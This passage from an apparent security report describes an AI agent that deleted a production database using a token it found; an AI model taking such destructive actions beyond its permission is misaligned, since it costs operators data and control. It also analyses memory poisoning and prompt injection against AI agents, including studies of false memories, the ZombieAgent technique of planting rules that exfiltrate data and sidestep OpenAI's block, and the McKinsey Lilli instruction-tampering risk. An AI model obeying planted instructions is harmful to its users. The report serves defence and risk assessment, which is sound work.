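| Instruction and configuration files | Everyone who uses the agent or project that loads the file | Restoring a version that staff have checked | Yes |
| Database records read later | Any agent, program or employee that reads the record | Correcting the record, in the backups as well | Yes |
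| New accounts and keys | Every system that the account or key opens | Disabling the account or cancelling the key | Yes |
| Scheduled jobs | The systems that the job can change | Deleting the job and reversing its changes | Yes |
| Deployed code | Everyone who runs the software | Releasing a clean version and getting users to install it | Yes |

An attacker can sometimes put content in these places without hijacking a system. Customers add database records whenever they submit a support ticket, and a downloaded code repository can include its own instruction file.

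An instruction injected into a memory, document, configuration file or database record does harm only if a model reads it again and obeys it, so a company can limit the harm by changing the model or removing the agent's tools. The accounts, scheduled jobs and deployed code that a hijacked agent leaves behind work without a model. A job that deletes records at three every morning will still run after the company switches off the agent and wipes its memory.

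Document stores differ from memory because the model does not choose what goes into them. Software splits the company's documents into passages and indexes them. When a user asks a question, the software adds the best-matching passages to the model's context. EchoLeak used such a store, and the attacker's email stayed in the mailbox until Copilot fetched it. Deleting the original document may not be enough, because its passages can stay in the index until the next update.

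A hijacked agent can write an injection into database records that it may read in later sessions. Suppose an attacker hijacks the retailer's write-access assistant and has it add an instruction to the notes on every customer's account. Each time a customer asks about an order, the assistant looks up the account and reads the instruction again, even if the original conversation ended weeks earlier.

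### How a false memory takes effect

An assistant's long-term memory may store a user's preferences, current projects or how an earlier task went. In some products the model saves notes with a tool call, and in others a separate program reads the conversation afterwards and selects what to keep. In a later session, the software adds all the notes or the most relevant ones to the model's context.

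Memory poisoning means getting an assistant to store a false note that serves the attacker. For example, a document might lead an assistant to record that its user always wants exported files copied to a certain outside address. The attack has to succeed at three steps:

1. The assistant writes the false entry to its memory.
2. The software retrieves the entry in a later session.
3. The model acts on it.

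The attack succeeds on a later task with probability *w* × *r* × *u*, where *w* is the share of attempts that write an entry, *r* is the share of written entries that the software retrieves for that task, and *u* is the share of retrieved entries that the model acts on. With invented rates of 50, 40 and 50 per cent, the probability is 10 per cent. Halving any one rate halves the probability.

However, the entry has to be written only once, and it can then take effect on any later task. At the same rates, a stored entry has a 20 per cent chance of taking effect on each task, and an 89 per cent chance of doing so at least once over ten independent tasks. Since half of the attempts never produce an entry, the attacker's overall chance is about 45 per cent. That chance can't rise above 50 per cent however long the user keeps working, so preventing the entry from being written matters most. The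 damage also grows with each further session that the entry affects.

### Measuring the three steps

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured each step on six models. The attacker controlled only a document the user gave the assistant, such as a news article, a legal filing or a piece of code. The researchers used a language model to write and refine a reusable template that could carry any false memory. They combined documents and false memories into 700 cases. In 200 of these, the false memory was meant to change what an agent did with its tools, and in the rest, what the assistant said in conversation.

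To test the later steps, the researchers mixed false memories into a pool of harmless ones and started a new session without the original document. For tests of agent actions, this session ran in a simulated environment built with OpenClaw. Half of the new tasks were related to the false memory.

The table gives the results for agent actions when the model managed its own memory and the later task was related. The last column is the product of the other three.

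| Model | Written | Retrieved | Acted on | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% | 79% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% | 69% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% | 67% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% | 4% |

Pulipaka and colleagues also calculated success rates across all three steps together, which ranged from 3 to 66 per cent. Multiplying the average rates for the separate steps gives higher figures for three of the models, most clearly GPT-5.4. That method is only an approximation, because the memories that are easiest to plant may not be the ones a model most readily acts on.

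Claude's result was low almost entirely because it seldom completed the first step, storing the false memory. Once the memory was in its context, Claude acted on it 60 per cent of the time. Users of that model would therefore have much less protection if a false entry got into the memory some other way.

When the later task was unrelated to the false memory, success across all three steps fell to between 0 and 5 per cent. The software retrieved the memory in only 13 to 18 per cent of those tasks, and the models mostly ignored it when it appeared. An attacker therefore has to guess what the user will ask for later. This may not be hard if the target is, say, an accountant who exports files every week.

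Between 41 and 74 per cent of false memories about conversation succeeded across all three steps on related requests, compared with at most 1 per cent on unrelated requests.

These rates depend on the memory software as well as the model. GPT-5.5 stored almost every false memory about conversation in a set-up that imitated ChatGPT, but fewer in set-ups that imitated Claude or Gemini. The researchers also tried some of their attacks on the public web versions of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi in 22 of 25. These tests confirm that the first step can work in real products, but the figures are not general success rates because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked.

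### Why OpenClaw and Hermes gave different results

One agent can be much easier for an attacker to poison than another running on the same model. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared OpenClaw with Hermes, an agent from Nous Research. Both ran on GPT-OSS-120B with their default settings. The 3,240 test cases covered tasks such as handling files, reading email and running code. After each task, another language model checked whether the agent's memory contained the attacker's instruction. The agent then received a related request in a new session.

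OpenClaw stored the instruction in 34 per cent of cases and Hermes in 67 per cent. Once stored, it influenced the later session 17 per cent of the time in OpenClaw and 65 per cent in Hermes. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall success rate for the attack of roughly 6 per cent in OpenClaw and 43 per cent in Hermes.

Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to the design of the two agents. Hermes saves information more freely. It also copies its memory into the model's standing instructions at the start of every session, so a false entry is always in the context. OpenClaw finds an entry only when the agent decides to search its memory. Forgetting less helps Hermes on long projects, but it also helps an attacker.

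Attacks that were written to memory more often did not always do more harm. One kind of attack hid an instruction that took effect when the user gave an ordinary answer such as "yes". OpenClaw stored this instruction 68 per cent of the time, but only 14 per cent of the stored entries affected a later session. It stored a plain request to remember something only 18 per cent of the time, but 44 per cent of those entries affected a later session. Overall, the two attacks succeeded about equally often, in 9 and 8 per cent of attempts.

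Hermes can also turn a completed task into a skill file to reuse on similar tasks. In 58 per cent of the relevant cases, the attacker's step ended up in such a file, and 62 per cent of these files influenced a later session. The researchers warn that Hermes revises its skills after using them and may build further steps around the false one. A user who later deleted it could break the rest of the procedure.

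The figures come from a single model. For email, Slack and web browsing, the test software gave the agent the attacker's text directly and labelled it as untrusted, whereas a real agent would have fetched it with a tool.

### Entries that look harmless

The false entry need not contain anything suspicious. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, tested ten models on 1,227 cases of three types. In the simplest type, a single record contains a false statement, such as that the company's software has moved to a new web address. In the second, the attacker spreads the statement over several records that are each plausible. One record might mention that there are two environments, another that the new one is faster, and a third its address. In the third type, an instruction lies dormant until a particular task comes up, such as the monthly financial report.

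Each case ended with a question designed to bring out the false entry. Without any defence, the models gave the attacker's answer in 55 to 67 per cent of cases. GPT-4o had the lowest rate and GPT-5, the newer model, the highest. On average, single records worked 45 per cent of the time, spread-out records 52 per cent and dormant instructions 77 per cent.

A check that compared each new record with the existing ones before saving it cut the rate for single records to 5 per cent. The rate was still 23 per cent for spread-out records and 28 per cent for dormant instructions. The check evaluates one record at a time, but the harm may arise only when several records combine or when the user later requests a particular task.

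Other filters had similar trouble. Dash and colleagues tested four tools for detecting prompt injection. The best caught 84 per cent of attacks that contained an obvious command, but only 43 per cent of those that resembled ordinary facts or records of past work. Retraining that tool did not help.

Warnings in the standing instructions worked well for some models. With carefully optimised warnings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stored none of the false memories that Pulipaka and colleagues tried to plant. Kimi K2.6, given the same warnings, stored 6 per cent of the false memories about conversation, rising to 65 per cent when the attack could adapt to the warnings.

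### Following one injection through many tasks

Most of these tests check a single later task. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) instead follows one injection through a long series of tasks. Its 155 series are drawn from office work, travel, banking and Slack. The agent normally reads the attacker's text once, in the first session, then carries on with ordinary tasks while its memory keeps changing. The researchers ran the series with five memory systems, mainly using GPT-5.6-Luna.

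In 93 of the series, all the tasks belonged to one field, such as banking. An ordinary injection made the agent pursue the attacker's goal on about 8 per cent of later tasks with the memory systems Graphiti and Mem0, and on about 21 per cent with A-MEM. When the researchers had another model improve the injected text for each memory system, the rates rose to between 9 per cent for Graphiti and 46 per cent for Letta.

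Graphiti's results show why storing an entry is not enough for an attacker. Some form of the ordinary injection got into its memory in 98 per cent of runs but was retrieved in only 33 per cent of later tasks. Graphiti keeps fairly complete records of what happened, but answers searches with short facts about how things are related. In one banking run the researchers inspected, the injection was in the full record but not in the facts Graphiti returned.

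False memories also multiplied. When an agent acts on a false entry, the memory system may save a record of the action that includes the attacker's instruction. With the improved injections, 37 to 63 per cent of the later sessions that retrieved poisoned material retrieved at least one such copy or rewritten entry. A user who deletes the original entry may therefore leave the attack in place. Several matching entries may also make the instruction look like established practice.

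### What happens when memory is already full

Real assistants have usually collected many genuine notes before an attacker reaches them. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026), Sunil, Sinha and colleagues examined whether an earlier attack, MINJA, would still work against such assistants. MINJA's developers had reported planting false entries in over 95 per cent of attempts and causing wrong results in over 70 per cent on most of their datasets.

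The test used an assistant that answers questions about hospital records and has one memory shared by all staff. The attacker is an ordinary user whose questions contain a false claim that one patient's data has moved to another patient's record. A colleague who later asks about the first patient may get the second patient's data, which could lead to the wrong treatment.

When the memory was empty, the attack worked 62 per cent of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53 per cent on Llama 3.1 8B. After the researchers added six genuine entries, two of them about the patient in question, the rates fell to 7 per cent and zero respectively. With GPT-4o-mini, the genuine entries mostly pushed the false ones out of the context. Llama still accepted the false claims in nearly every attempt, but followed the correct examples.

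The protection weakened when the assistant retrieved more entries for each question. With ten entries instead of three, the attack succeeded 38 per cent of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 27 per cent on Llama.

Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be much harder in a hospital with millions of records. Their test, which used six entries, one pair of patients and two small, older models, is too limited to support that conclusion. Their assistant chose entries by counting how many letters differed between each entry and the question. An attacker who knew this could word the false entries to match likely questions.

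The other experiments suggest that genuine entries help mainly when they cover the same subject as the false one. When Pulipaka and colleagues mixed false memories with harmless ones, the software still retrieved at least 94 per cent of the false ones for related agent tasks. If the only note about where to send exported files is false, the software may still retrieve it from among a thousand notes about other subjects.

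In MemoryDojo, an injection affected far fewer later tasks when the agent's memory already held a long history. The researchers filled the memory with about 48 harmless conversations before the injection and ran 31 series of tasks from mixed fields. The injection affected between 0 and 5 per cent of later tasks, depending on the memory system, and every system did better than in the same series without the history. Letta had been among the easiest systems to poison, but with the history, none of its later tasks were affected.

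A low rate per task can still add up over a run. Memora had the highest rate in this test, at 5.3 per cent of later tasks, and the attacker's goal came up at least once in 45 per cent of its runs.

Scoring memory entries for trustworthiness did not reliably keep false ones out. Sunil and colleagues had a model rate each entry before saving it. GPT-4o-mini rejected all 23 entries it rated, so the memory stayed safe but empty. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 82 of 151 with the highest possible score, and 54 of those were malicious.

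### Why the success rates are not comparable

The five studies report rates from 0 to over 70 per cent, partly because they count different things.

| Study | What it tested | Later task | What the rate counts | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Six models, agent actions | Related or unrelated to the false memory | Attacks that succeed at all three steps | 3–66% if related, 0–5% if not |
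| Dash and colleagues | OpenClaw and Hermes on one model | Related | Stored entries that influence a later session | 17% and 65% |
| Gao and colleagues | Ten models, three memory designs | Question designed to bring out the entry | Answers that match the attacker's | 55–67% |
| Yang and colleagues | Five memory systems, mainly one model | Whatever comes next in the series | Later tasks on which the agent pursues the attacker's goal | 8–21%, or 0–5% after a long history |
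| Sunil and colleagues | Two small models, hospital records | Question about the affected patient | Answers with the wrong patient's data | 53–62% with an empty memory, 0–7% with six genuine entries |

The 67 per cent in MemPoison and the 5 per cent in MemoryDojo can both be right. MemPoison uses one question that the false entry is bound to affect if it works at all. MemoryDojo also counts the many later tasks for which the entry is irrelevant. The 65 per cent for Hermes counts only the attempts that got an entry written, so it is not comparable with the 66 per cent at the top of the range in *Hidden in Memory*.

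In the hospital test, the attacker is a user of the assistant and can send it several questions, while in *Hidden in Memory* the attacker can act only through a document that somebody else opens. The first case matters more to a company whose customers share one memory, and the second matters more to a company whose staff each have their own assistant.

The retailer's support assistant handles the same few kinds of request all day, so an attacker can easily write a false memory related to the next request. The lower rates for unrelated tasks would therefore be little reassurance to the retailer, especially if all its customers shared the assistant's memory.

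### ZombieAgent

ChatGPT had the same weakness in 2025. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how Zvika Babo, a researcher at the security company, used one file to plant lasting instructions in the assistant's memory. At the time, ChatGPT could read a user's email and files if the user had connected services such as Gmail and Google Drive.

The user had to share the attacker's file with ChatGPT only once. Text in the file made ChatGPT save two rules: to look up a certain email from the attacker before each reply and follow its instructions, and to save any sensitive information the user mentioned. The rules still applied when the user opened a new chat. ChatGPT sent data out by opening web addresses that the attacker had prepared.

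OpenAI had tried to prevent this by blocking ChatGPT from using its memory in a chat once that chat had used a connected service. But Babo found that ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then use a connected service. The stored rule pointed to an email, so it was short and did not have to contain the web addresses, which ChatGPT would have refused to open from memory.

The planted rules needed a connection to the user's email, but false memories can do harm without that access. Radware also changed a user's stored medical history, and ChatGPT then gave harmful medical advice. A chatbot with long-term memory and no other tools could make the same mistake in every later conversation on the subject. The user would have to check the saved memories to find the cause.

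Babo reported the problem on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. Radware published its findings on 8 January 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. The work was a demonstration, and Radware reports no victims. Radware sells protection against such attacks, and it gives a 100 per cent success rate for one version of the attack without giving the number of attempts. Still, BugCrowd, the service that handled the report, reproduced the problem. *HackedGPT*, by the security company Tenable, also lists persistence among seven weaknesses and attack techniques that Tenable found in ChatGPT.

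### Instructions in McKinsey's database

A false memory usually affects one user, and only when the software retrieves it. An attacker who can change an assistant's standing instructions affects every conversation, because the software always adds those instructions to the context. Only the last of the three steps remains uncertain.

In March 2026 the security company CodeWall reported that somebody could have done this to Lilli, an internal assistant at the consulting firm McKinsey. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the firm has over 43,000 employees, and more than 70 per cent of them used Lilli. CodeWall pointed its own hacking agent at the platform from outside, without hijacking Lilli itself. The agent found 22 access points that did not require a login, one of which was open to SQL injection, an older type of attack on databases.

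CodeWall says its agent gained read and write access to the whole production database within two hours. The database held Lilli's standing instructions, including its rules on what to refuse and how to cite sources. With write access, an attacker could have replaced these instructions with a single database command, without releasing new code. Lilli might then have given consultants subtly wrong financial advice, or put confidential information into text they would pass on to clients. CodeWall does not claim to have changed any instructions.

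McKinsey learned of the problem on 1 March and closed the unprotected access points the next day. An outside firm investigated and found no evidence that CodeWall or anyone else had accessed client data, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours*.

The security analyst Edward Kiledjian considers the weakness credible but the report overstated. In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform* (2026), he objects that CodeWall does not separate what its agent could have reached from what it read or copied. CodeWall lists 46.5 million chat messages and 728,000 files, but these may be counts of database rows. McKinsey's statement concerns data that somebody accessed, so the two accounts do not necessarily conflict. D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, adds that CodeWall did not publish the exact commands it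 used, which makes its account hard to verify.

CodeWall also claims that a changed instruction "leaves no log trail". Kiledjian calls this too absolute, because a company may log changes to its database or keep earlier versions of the instructions. He agrees that many organisations have not planned for this kind of attack. CodeWall was looking for customers when it published the report, so it had a reason to overstate the danger.

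The finding is therefore good evidence that a large company kept its assistant's instructions in a database with a serious security hole, but weaker evidence that an outsider could have changed them unnoticed. A hijacked agent would not need the hole if its credential let it write to the table holding the instructions. If the retailer stores its assistant's instructions in the customer database, the assistant with write access could replace them during one hijacked conversation, and every later customer would talk to an assistant following the attacker's instructions. Once staff noticed that the answers had changed, they could restore the original instructions from a saved copy in minutes.

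## Estimating and scoring the damage

The simplest way for a company to estimate its expected loss from a hijacked agent is to multiply the probability *P* of a hijacking by the loss *L* it could cause. Attack tests give a rough estimate of *P*. The loss depends mostly on the agent's credentials and the company's backups, so the company can work out much of it from its own records.

An expected loss is an average, and a small company may not survive long enough for the average to matter. A 1 per cent chance of losing £10 million has an expected cost of £100,000, but a company with £1 million in the bank would go bankrupt if it happened. Such a company should consider *L* alone, as in the NCSC's worst-case rule.

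### How repeated attempts raise the odds

Attack tests usually report the success rate for one attempt, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, 63 per cent in 100 and 95 per cent in 300. Halving the success rate to 0.5 per cent reduces the chance over 100 attempts by less than half, from 63 to 39 per cent. Halving the loss from a successful attack halves the expected loss however many attempts are made.

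The assumption of independence can matter a lot. Suppose the average rate is 1 per cent because one wording in 100 always works and the other 99 never do. An attacker who picks one wording at random and sends it 100 times still has a 1 per cent chance, while one who sends each wording once is certain to succeed. A long run of failures may also alert the company's staff. The formula therefore gives a reasonable first estimate, which may be too high or too low.

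In laboratory tests, attacks on agents often succeed far more than 1 per cent of the time. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on the OpenClaw agent running on three models.

| Model | No defence | With defences | At least one success in ten attempts, with defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37% | 28% | 96% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 22% | 92% |
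| DeepSeek-R1 | 31% | 19% | 88% |

The last column gives the formula's results for the defended rates, assuming that attempts are independent. The defences, which included checking commands before the agent ran them, would slow a persistent attacker but not stop one.

These rates should be treated with some caution. Between 7 and 10 per cent of runs counted as compromised even without an injection, because the agents made ordinary errors. The attacks were fixed in advance, so an attacker who adapted might do better. GPT-5.2 is also older than the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 models in some of the tests and incidents described above.

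The same formula applies when a company runs several agents and carries out an action if any of them proposes it. In Jamshidi and colleagues' tests, attackers compromised a single agent in 24 per cent of trials and a group of seven in 86 per cent, close to the 85 per cent the formula predicts. When at least half of the agents had to propose the same action, the rate for seven agents fell to 48 per cent.

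That last figure is hard to reconcile with the others. Seven agents that each fail 24 per cent of the time produce an average of 1.68 failures per trial. For four or more to fail in 48 per cent of trials, the average would have to be at least 4 × 0.48, or 1.92. Either the agents in the group failed more often than the single agent did, or the two tests counted failures differently. A majority vote plausibly helps, but these numbers are weak evidence of how much.

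### Four kinds of loss

Four quantities cover most of the direct damage to a business like the retailer.

- Disclosure: the number of records that the attacker copies.
- Alteration: orders per hour multiplied by the detection time in hours.
- Destruction: orders per hour multiplied by the age in hours of the newest backup that survives.
- Persistence: the number of later sessions multiplied by the share in which the attacker's planted material takes effect.

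The retailer has 200,000 customer records and takes 500 orders an hour. Suppose its staff notice altered orders after six hours. It keeps hourly backups in its cloud account and sends one copy a day to a separate company. An assistant with write access to the database can't alter or delete any of these backups, but one that controls the cloud account can delete the hourly ones. In the worst case, the remaining copy is 24 hours old.

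| Setup | Calculation | Main loss |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | One hijacked chat | One conversation disclosed |
| Read access | All records that the credential opens | 200,000 records disclosed |
| Write access | 500 orders × 6 hours | 3,000 altered orders |
| Cloud control | 500 orders × 24 hours | 12,000 lost orders |

An attacker with write access could also delete the orders, but the retailer would restore an hourly backup and lose at most about 500 orders. Under these assumptions, alteration is the bigger danger.

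The figure of 3,000 assumes the attacker alters every order, which customers would soon notice. The quieter attack described earlier, which misdirects 1 per cent of parcels for 30 days, would affect 3,600 parcels, so the retailer should calculate the loss for both.

The table leaves out persistence because any of the three agents could cause it if it had long-term memory or could write to something it later reads. Suppose the assistant handles 2,000 conversations a day, and a planted note survives for ten days and affects 5 per cent of the conversations in that time. The attacker would then influence 1,000 conversations. The 5 per cent is invented, and the memory-poisoning tests gave rates both far below and far above it.

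### Which losses add up

Losses from leaked data add to all other losses, because no backup can undo a leak. A retailer that suffers both a leak and a deletion bears the full loss from each.

Altered and lost orders can overlap. If the attacker alters orders for six hours and then destroys the database, the 3,000 altered orders are among the 12,000 that arrived since the last surviving backup, so the attack has affected 12,000 orders, not 15,000. An altered order can still add two costs, because the retailer has to reconstruct its record and also replace the goods if they went to the wrong address.

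Persistence can also lead to double counting. If a planted note makes the assistant alter orders in later sessions, those orders already appear in the alteration figure. The retailer should count the later sessions separately only for other harm, such as false answers to customers. Sales the retailer misses while the shop is closed are a further loss, because those orders were never placed and so can't be restored from a backup.

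The retailer needs a common unit to add up records and orders. Suppose each disclosed record costs £4 in notifications and compensation, each altered order £40 in goods, and each lost order £15 in staff time and refunds. For simplicity, a disclosed conversation costs the same as a disclosed record. The worst case in each setup includes everything the attacker could do in earlier setups.

| Setup | Worst-case loss | Expected loss at *P* = 63% |
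|---|---|---|
| Text only | £4 | About £2.50 |
| Read access | £800,000 | About £507,000 |
| Write access | £920,000 | About £583,000 |
| Cloud control | £1,100,000 | About £697,000 |

With these prices, most of the increase comes from the step between text-only and read access. If a disclosed record costs only 10p, perhaps because it contains just a first name and a shoe size, the worst case is £20,000 with read access, £140,000 with write access and £320,000 with cloud control, so most of the increase comes after read access. A company should therefore put most of its effort into estimating the inputs that change the result, which here means the cost of a disclosed record.

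### Scoring the four setups with CVSS

Security teams often need a severity score before anyone has estimated the loss in pounds. They usually use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software weaknesses from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US non-profit that supports security response teams, manages the standard. Version 4.0 is available, but public records for flaws such as EchoLeak still use version 3.1.

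A CVSS base score combines the ease of an attack with its impact. To compare the retailer's setups, the scores below keep the ease of attack constant. The attacker works over the network (AV:N), needs no special conditions (AC:L), starts with no privileges (PR:N) and does not depend on another person's action (UI:N). These codes are the same in all four vectors, so the table gives only the codes that follow them, which describe the impact. C, I and A stand for confidentiality, integrity and availability, each with a loss of none (N), low (L) or high (H). S records whether the damage stays within the vulnerable system's security scope (U, for unchanged) or spreads beyond it (C, for changed).

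| Setup | Rest of the vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | S:U/C:L/I:N/A:N | 5.3 |
| Read access | S:U/C:H/I:N/A:N | 7.5 |
| Write access | S:U/C:H/I:H/A:N | 9.1 |
| Cloud control | S:C/C:H/I:H/A:H | 10.0 |

The scores follow from NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes. A low loss has a weight of 0.22 and a high loss 0.56. The equations first combine the three losses into one number:

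*B* = 1 − (1 − *C*) × (1 − *I*) × (1 − *A*)

If the scope is unchanged, the impact is 6.42 × *B*. The calculation then adds the ease of attack, which is about 3.89 in all four setups, and rounds the total up to one decimal place. For read access, *B* is 0.56, so the impact is about 3.60 and the total of 7.48 rounds up to 7.5. If the scope changes, the calculation uses a different impact formula and multiplies the total by 1.08. The cloud setup would reach 10.7, but the equations cap the score at 10.

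Several of these ratings are debatable. The write-access vector assumes that the attacker only alters data. If the attacker deletes the customer table and the shop stops working, the availability loss is also high and the score rises to 9.8. FIRST treats a database that serves only one application as part of that application's scope, but the retailer's database also serves its website. A scorer could therefore mark the scope as changed, which would raise read access to 8.6 and write access to 10.0, the same score as cloud control.

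An indirect injection may also depend on a customer asking the assistant a question. If the scorer counts that as user interaction, the four scores become 4.3, 6.5, 8.1 and 9.6, but their order stays the same.

Such choices have produced different public scores for EchoLeak. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3, as reported in Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), assuming a changed scope and some loss of integrity. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* lists a score of 7.5, with an unchanged scope and no loss of integrity. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to include the vector, so readers can see where the scores differ.

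### What a ten-point scale leaves out

Between the text-only and read-access setups, the disclosure grows from one conversation to 200,000 records, but the score rises only from 5.3 to 7.5. FIRST defines a high loss of confidentiality as the disclosure of everything in the affected system, or of some information with a direct and serious impact. Once a leak meets that definition, more records do not raise the score, so the retailer would still score 7.5 if it had 200 million customers.

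The standard also doesn't account for time. An agent that alters orders for six hours gets the same score as one that alters them for six weeks, and a day-old backup counts the same as an hour-old one.

FIRST lists the number of customers and the money lost in a breach among the factors outside the scope of CVSS, and advises organisations to consider them separately. The base score helps people compare weaknesses in products that many companies use, and no single number of records would apply to all those companies.

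A company can adjust the score to its own circumstances, but the adjusted score still doesn't reflect scale. If the retailer marks confidentiality as especially important, its read-access score rises from 7.5 to 9.3. The write-access score rises only from 9.1 to 9.8, because the equations also cap the combined impact. The gap between the two scores therefore shrinks from 1.6 points to 0.5.

CVSS scores for prompt injection can depend more on the attack technique than on the damage. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) scored eight injection attacks between 5.9 and 9.3. Seven of them had identical impact ratings: low for confidentiality, high for integrity and none for availability. Those seven scores differed only because of how easy each attack was and whether its effects crossed a security boundary. A company that used these scores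 to decide which agent to restrict first would learn little about what each agent could destroy.

### The Injection Amplification Factor

Jamshidi and colleagues propose a measure designed for agents. They first give the system a privilege score, which rises with the number of credentials it can use and, more slowly, with the number of different actions it can take. The Injection Amplification Factor (IAF) then compares how much that score changes with and without an attack:

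IAF = change in privilege with the injection ÷ change in privilege on the same task without it

A value above 1 means the agent gained more authority under attack than it would during ordinary work. This measure could help a company find agents that pick up keys while they work, like the one that deleted the PocketOS database.

The paper defines the IAF but reports no value for it. It does report an average privilege gain of 0.03 in ordinary runs and 0.21 in runs with an injection. Dividing the two gives 7, but a ratio of averages can differ greatly from the average ratio. The IAF is also undefined for tasks in which the agent normally gains no privilege, and such tasks ought to be common in a well-designed system.

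The evidence on defences is also inconsistent. The average gain falls by 0.12 (from 0.21 to 0.09) in one set of results, but by only 0.02 in another.

Even a reliable IAF would leave out much of the danger, because it measures only the authority an agent gains, not the authority it started with. The privilege score goes up if the retailer's read-access assistant finds a key to the company newsletter, but doesn't change if the cloud-control assistant deletes the whole shop with credentials it already has. The score also counts credentials regardless of what they open, so a key to one record adds as much as a key to 200,000.

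### OWASP's 2026 ranking

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranks types of risk instead of scoring individual systems. In August 2026 it moved "excessive agency" from sixth to third in its list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Prompt injection stayed first and disclosure of sensitive information stayed second.

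Excessive agency means that a system has more functions, permissions or freedom to act than it needs. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the weakness that lets a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output cause damaging actions. The category therefore includes accidents, such as the one at PocketOS, as well as attacks.

The 2026 list was the first to use incident data. ReversingLabs, a software security company, reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents and found enough detail to classify 6,639. A vote among practitioners still made up three-quarters of each ranking, and the incidents made up the rest. The organisers gave the vote more weight because one unusual year of data could otherwise distort the list.

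Prompt injection ranked far higher in the vote than in the incident data, which alone would not have put it in the top ten. OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to prevent injections, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if criminals seldom use the technique, or if companies record the data theft but never find out how the thief got in.

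Expert judgement and the record seem to agree better on excessive agency. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity said they agree most clearly on this risk, in a statement that OWASP (2026) published with the list. Zenity supports the project and works in agent security, so his assessment is not neutral.

Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that he was sceptical of the new ranking. He argues that an AI system needs considerable freedom to find and repair its own security gaps, and that restricting it could leave a company less secure. But the permissions that let an agent make those repairs may also let it cause the damage the ranking covers, so a company that accepts his view still needs to know how much it could lose.

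The list ranks risks by combining how often they occur with how worried practitioners are about them, so a higher rank does not mean a larger loss per incident. It gives no estimate of losses in records or money. It can help the retailer decide which types of risk to examine, but the retailer would still have to calculate its own losses.

### Does severity depend on authority?

Surapani and colleagues argue that the severity of an injection grows with the hijacked agent's authority, not with the sophistication of the prompt. They base this on treating injection as a confused deputy problem and do not test it experimentally.

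Some of the evidence described earlier supports them. The PocketOS agent destroyed a production database without any malicious prompt, because the token it found allowed the deletion. In NetInjectBench, blocking the configuration tool reduced unsafe configuration changes to zero, even though the models and the injected text stayed the same.

A better prompt can raise an attack's chance of success, as the plausible injections in NetInjectBench did. It can also use more of the agent's authority, such as by altering records quietly instead of deleting them. The agent's authority limits how much the company can lose, and the attacker's skill affects how much of that loss occurs.

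Models might also refuse severe actions more often than mild ones, which would weaken the link between authority and expected loss. Suppose a model carries out 20 per cent of injected requests for a customer report worth £10,000 to the retailer, but only 0.5 per cent of injected orders to destroy data worth £180,000. The expected loss per attempt is then higher for the report (£2,000) than for the destruction (£900).

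Repeated attempts reverse this. After 100 independent attempts, the attacker has almost certainly obtained the report, at a cost of £10,000. The chance that at least one order to destroy the data has succeeded has risen to 39 per cent, so the expected cost of destruction is about £71,000. The refusal rate would have to be extremely high to offset such a large loss.

To refuse a severe action, the model must also recognise that it is severe. This is difficult because the same command can be harmless in one environment and disastrous in another. An attacker can exploit this by describing production data as a test copy.

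A text-only system with a huge audience is a more serious counterexample. At the rates assumed earlier for the retailer's help pages, if two million people asked a popular chatbot a question that led it to a poisoned page, 50,000 would act on a false answer. An agent that can issue a single £50 refund has more authority than the chatbot but can do far less harm. The incident data behind OWASP's list also suggests that false information often causes trouble, whether or not anybody planted it. Misinformation was among the most frequent types of incident, although practitioners' votes lowered it to seventh place.

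This counterexample refutes the claim if authority means only tools and credentials, but not if severity depends on everything the hijacked system can affect, including the people who trust its answers. A company assessing a chatbot should therefore count its users as carefully as it counts an agent's permissions.

Read access can be more dangerous than write access, so companies also cannot rank permissions on a single scale from reading to writing. At £4 a record, an agent that could only read would cost the retailer £800,000 by copying its customer database, while one that could only write would cost it £300,000 in total by altering 3,000 orders and destroying 12,000. CVSS does not capture this difference, because it gives a high loss of confidentiality and a high loss of integrity the same weight.

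Giving an agent another permission can never reduce the worst-case loss, because an attacker can ignore the permission. This holds for one system whose permissions grow, such as the retailer's assistant, but a company can't use it to compare two systems with different permissions, data and audiences.

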